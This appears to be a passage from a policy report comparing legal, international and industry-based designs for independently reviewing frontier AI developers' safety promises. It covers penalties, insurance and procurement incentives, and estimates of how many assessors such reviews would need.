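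When a developer weakens its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, an auditor who checks only compliance may find nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to justify such a change publicly within 30 days, as California already does. It would also have a licensed verifier judge whether the remaining safeguards were adequate, which no current American law does. The other members of an industry body would be poor critics of Anthropic's change, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pledges to pause.

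Under the two-tier design, a developer could drop any promise that went beyond the international minimum without affecting its country's certificate. This would be fair to companies that had volunteered more than the minimum, but it would leave their customers unprotected unless the national authority reported the change. A government that lowered its rules below the minimum would risk losing its certificate.

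Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing access to a licensed verifier could cost a developer up to $365 million for a single violation that lasted a year. For a developer that only just reached the top tier, with revenue averaging $1.7 billion a year, that would be more than a fifth of its revenue. For one with $50 billion a year it would be less than 1%, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order might matter more. The verifier would also have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. Officials could ask the Commerce Department to review what a company had redacted from the public version, and the department would have to decide within 30 days.

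Trager and colleagues' design removes one common reason for refusing inspection. The international inspectors would examine the national regulator, so a developer would not have to show its model weights to officials from rival countries. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might otherwise use the monitoring to get hold of the leading companies' technology. The drawback is that the inspectors would have to trust the regulator's account of what it saw, unless they could reread a sample of its files under strict security.

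The designs differ most clearly in the fourth case. Suppose a developer is based in a country with no AI regulator and offers its models only there and in neighbouring countries. Neither an American standards body nor an auditor whose authority came from American law would have any power over it. Trager and colleagues would have the international organisation monitor such companies directly, as a service to governments that lack the capacity to do so. The government would have to consent, but if it refused, the country would lose access to chips and export markets. If the country had little of either to lose, the developer would go unreviewed under all three designs.

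### What a bad finding costs

Law is the most reliable way to enforce a review's findings, because a fine or a ban doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the report. But laws take a long time to pass, so each of the three designs would have to rely on something weaker for some time.

Insurance sounds like a substitute, but the price of a policy may be too small to notice. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim in a given year at one in 1,000:

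expected cost = $1 billion × 1/1,000 = $1 million

If a bad finding made the insurer think the chance was one in 200, the expected cost would rise to $5 million. A company that spends billions on a single generation of models could pay the extra $4 million without changing anything. The insurer would also ignore harm beyond the $1 billion it had agreed to cover, and the worst catastrophes would exceed that amount. Insurance would matter far more if the law required cover and an insurer could refuse to provide it. An insurer might then insist on seeing a recent review, much as the nuclear industry's insurer considers INPO's ratings.

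Procurement is quicker, because a government can often change what it buys without waiting for a new regulator. A health ministry could require every AI supplier to have been reviewed within the past year, with every promise about its most capable model verified. The threat of losing the ministry's business is credible only if the ministry can switch suppliers. Once thousands of its staff depend on one developer's model, officials will be tempted to grant a waiver, so the contract should state what happens after a bad finding.

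Business customers could do the same, and Fathom is counting on them to prefer verified products. But these customers are likely to care most about failures that could hurt them, such as leaked data. A bank choosing a model for its call centre has no particular reason to pay more for one whose developer has tested whether it could help with biological weapons. Reputation alone seems to be an even weaker incentive, since companies stopped cooperating with Stanford's transparency index after scoring poorly.

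Fathom's proposal, by contrast, would reward a good finding with protection in court. This could persuade developers to cooperate, but it would also make a lenient auditor more harmful, because a victim who sued a developer would first have to overcome a favourable report that the developer had paid for.

### Eighty-four places

Whoever runs the reviews will need people. For its most demanding assessments, the Basel Committee uses a leader and six assessors. With a team of that size for each of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025, a yearly round would need:

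7 people × 12 developers = 84 places

Having three or four separate reviewers read each draft report would add 36 to 48 places, though one person could read several reports. The estimate also leaves out support staff and the eight Seoul signatories for which METR found no framework.

If each of the 84 places required half of someone's time for six months, the work would take 21 person-years. METR's assessment at Anthropic suggests that this could be too low, since it took about half a person-year to study essentially one question at one company. Eight questions of that difficulty at twelve companies would take about 50 person-years. Many promises are easier to check than the speed of AI research, so the true figure is probably between 21 and 50.

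Under an industry body, twelve developers could each lend seven people. That would be easy for Google but hard for a small company such as Magic, so the largest developers would probably supply most of the reviewers. Private auditors would have to compete with the developers, which pay very well, to recruit all 84. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's plan for outside evaluation depends on assessor institutions that have yet to be built.

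A two-tier system would divide the places by country. The United States would need 63 for its nine developers, while Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would need seven each. The international body would need another 28 to review all four authorities in one year, or seven a year if it reviewed one each year. Seven specialists may be hard to find in a country with only one leading developer, because most local experts will have worked for it. A shared pool of assessors, like the roster from which the Basel Committee draws its teams, would let those three countries borrow people from one another.
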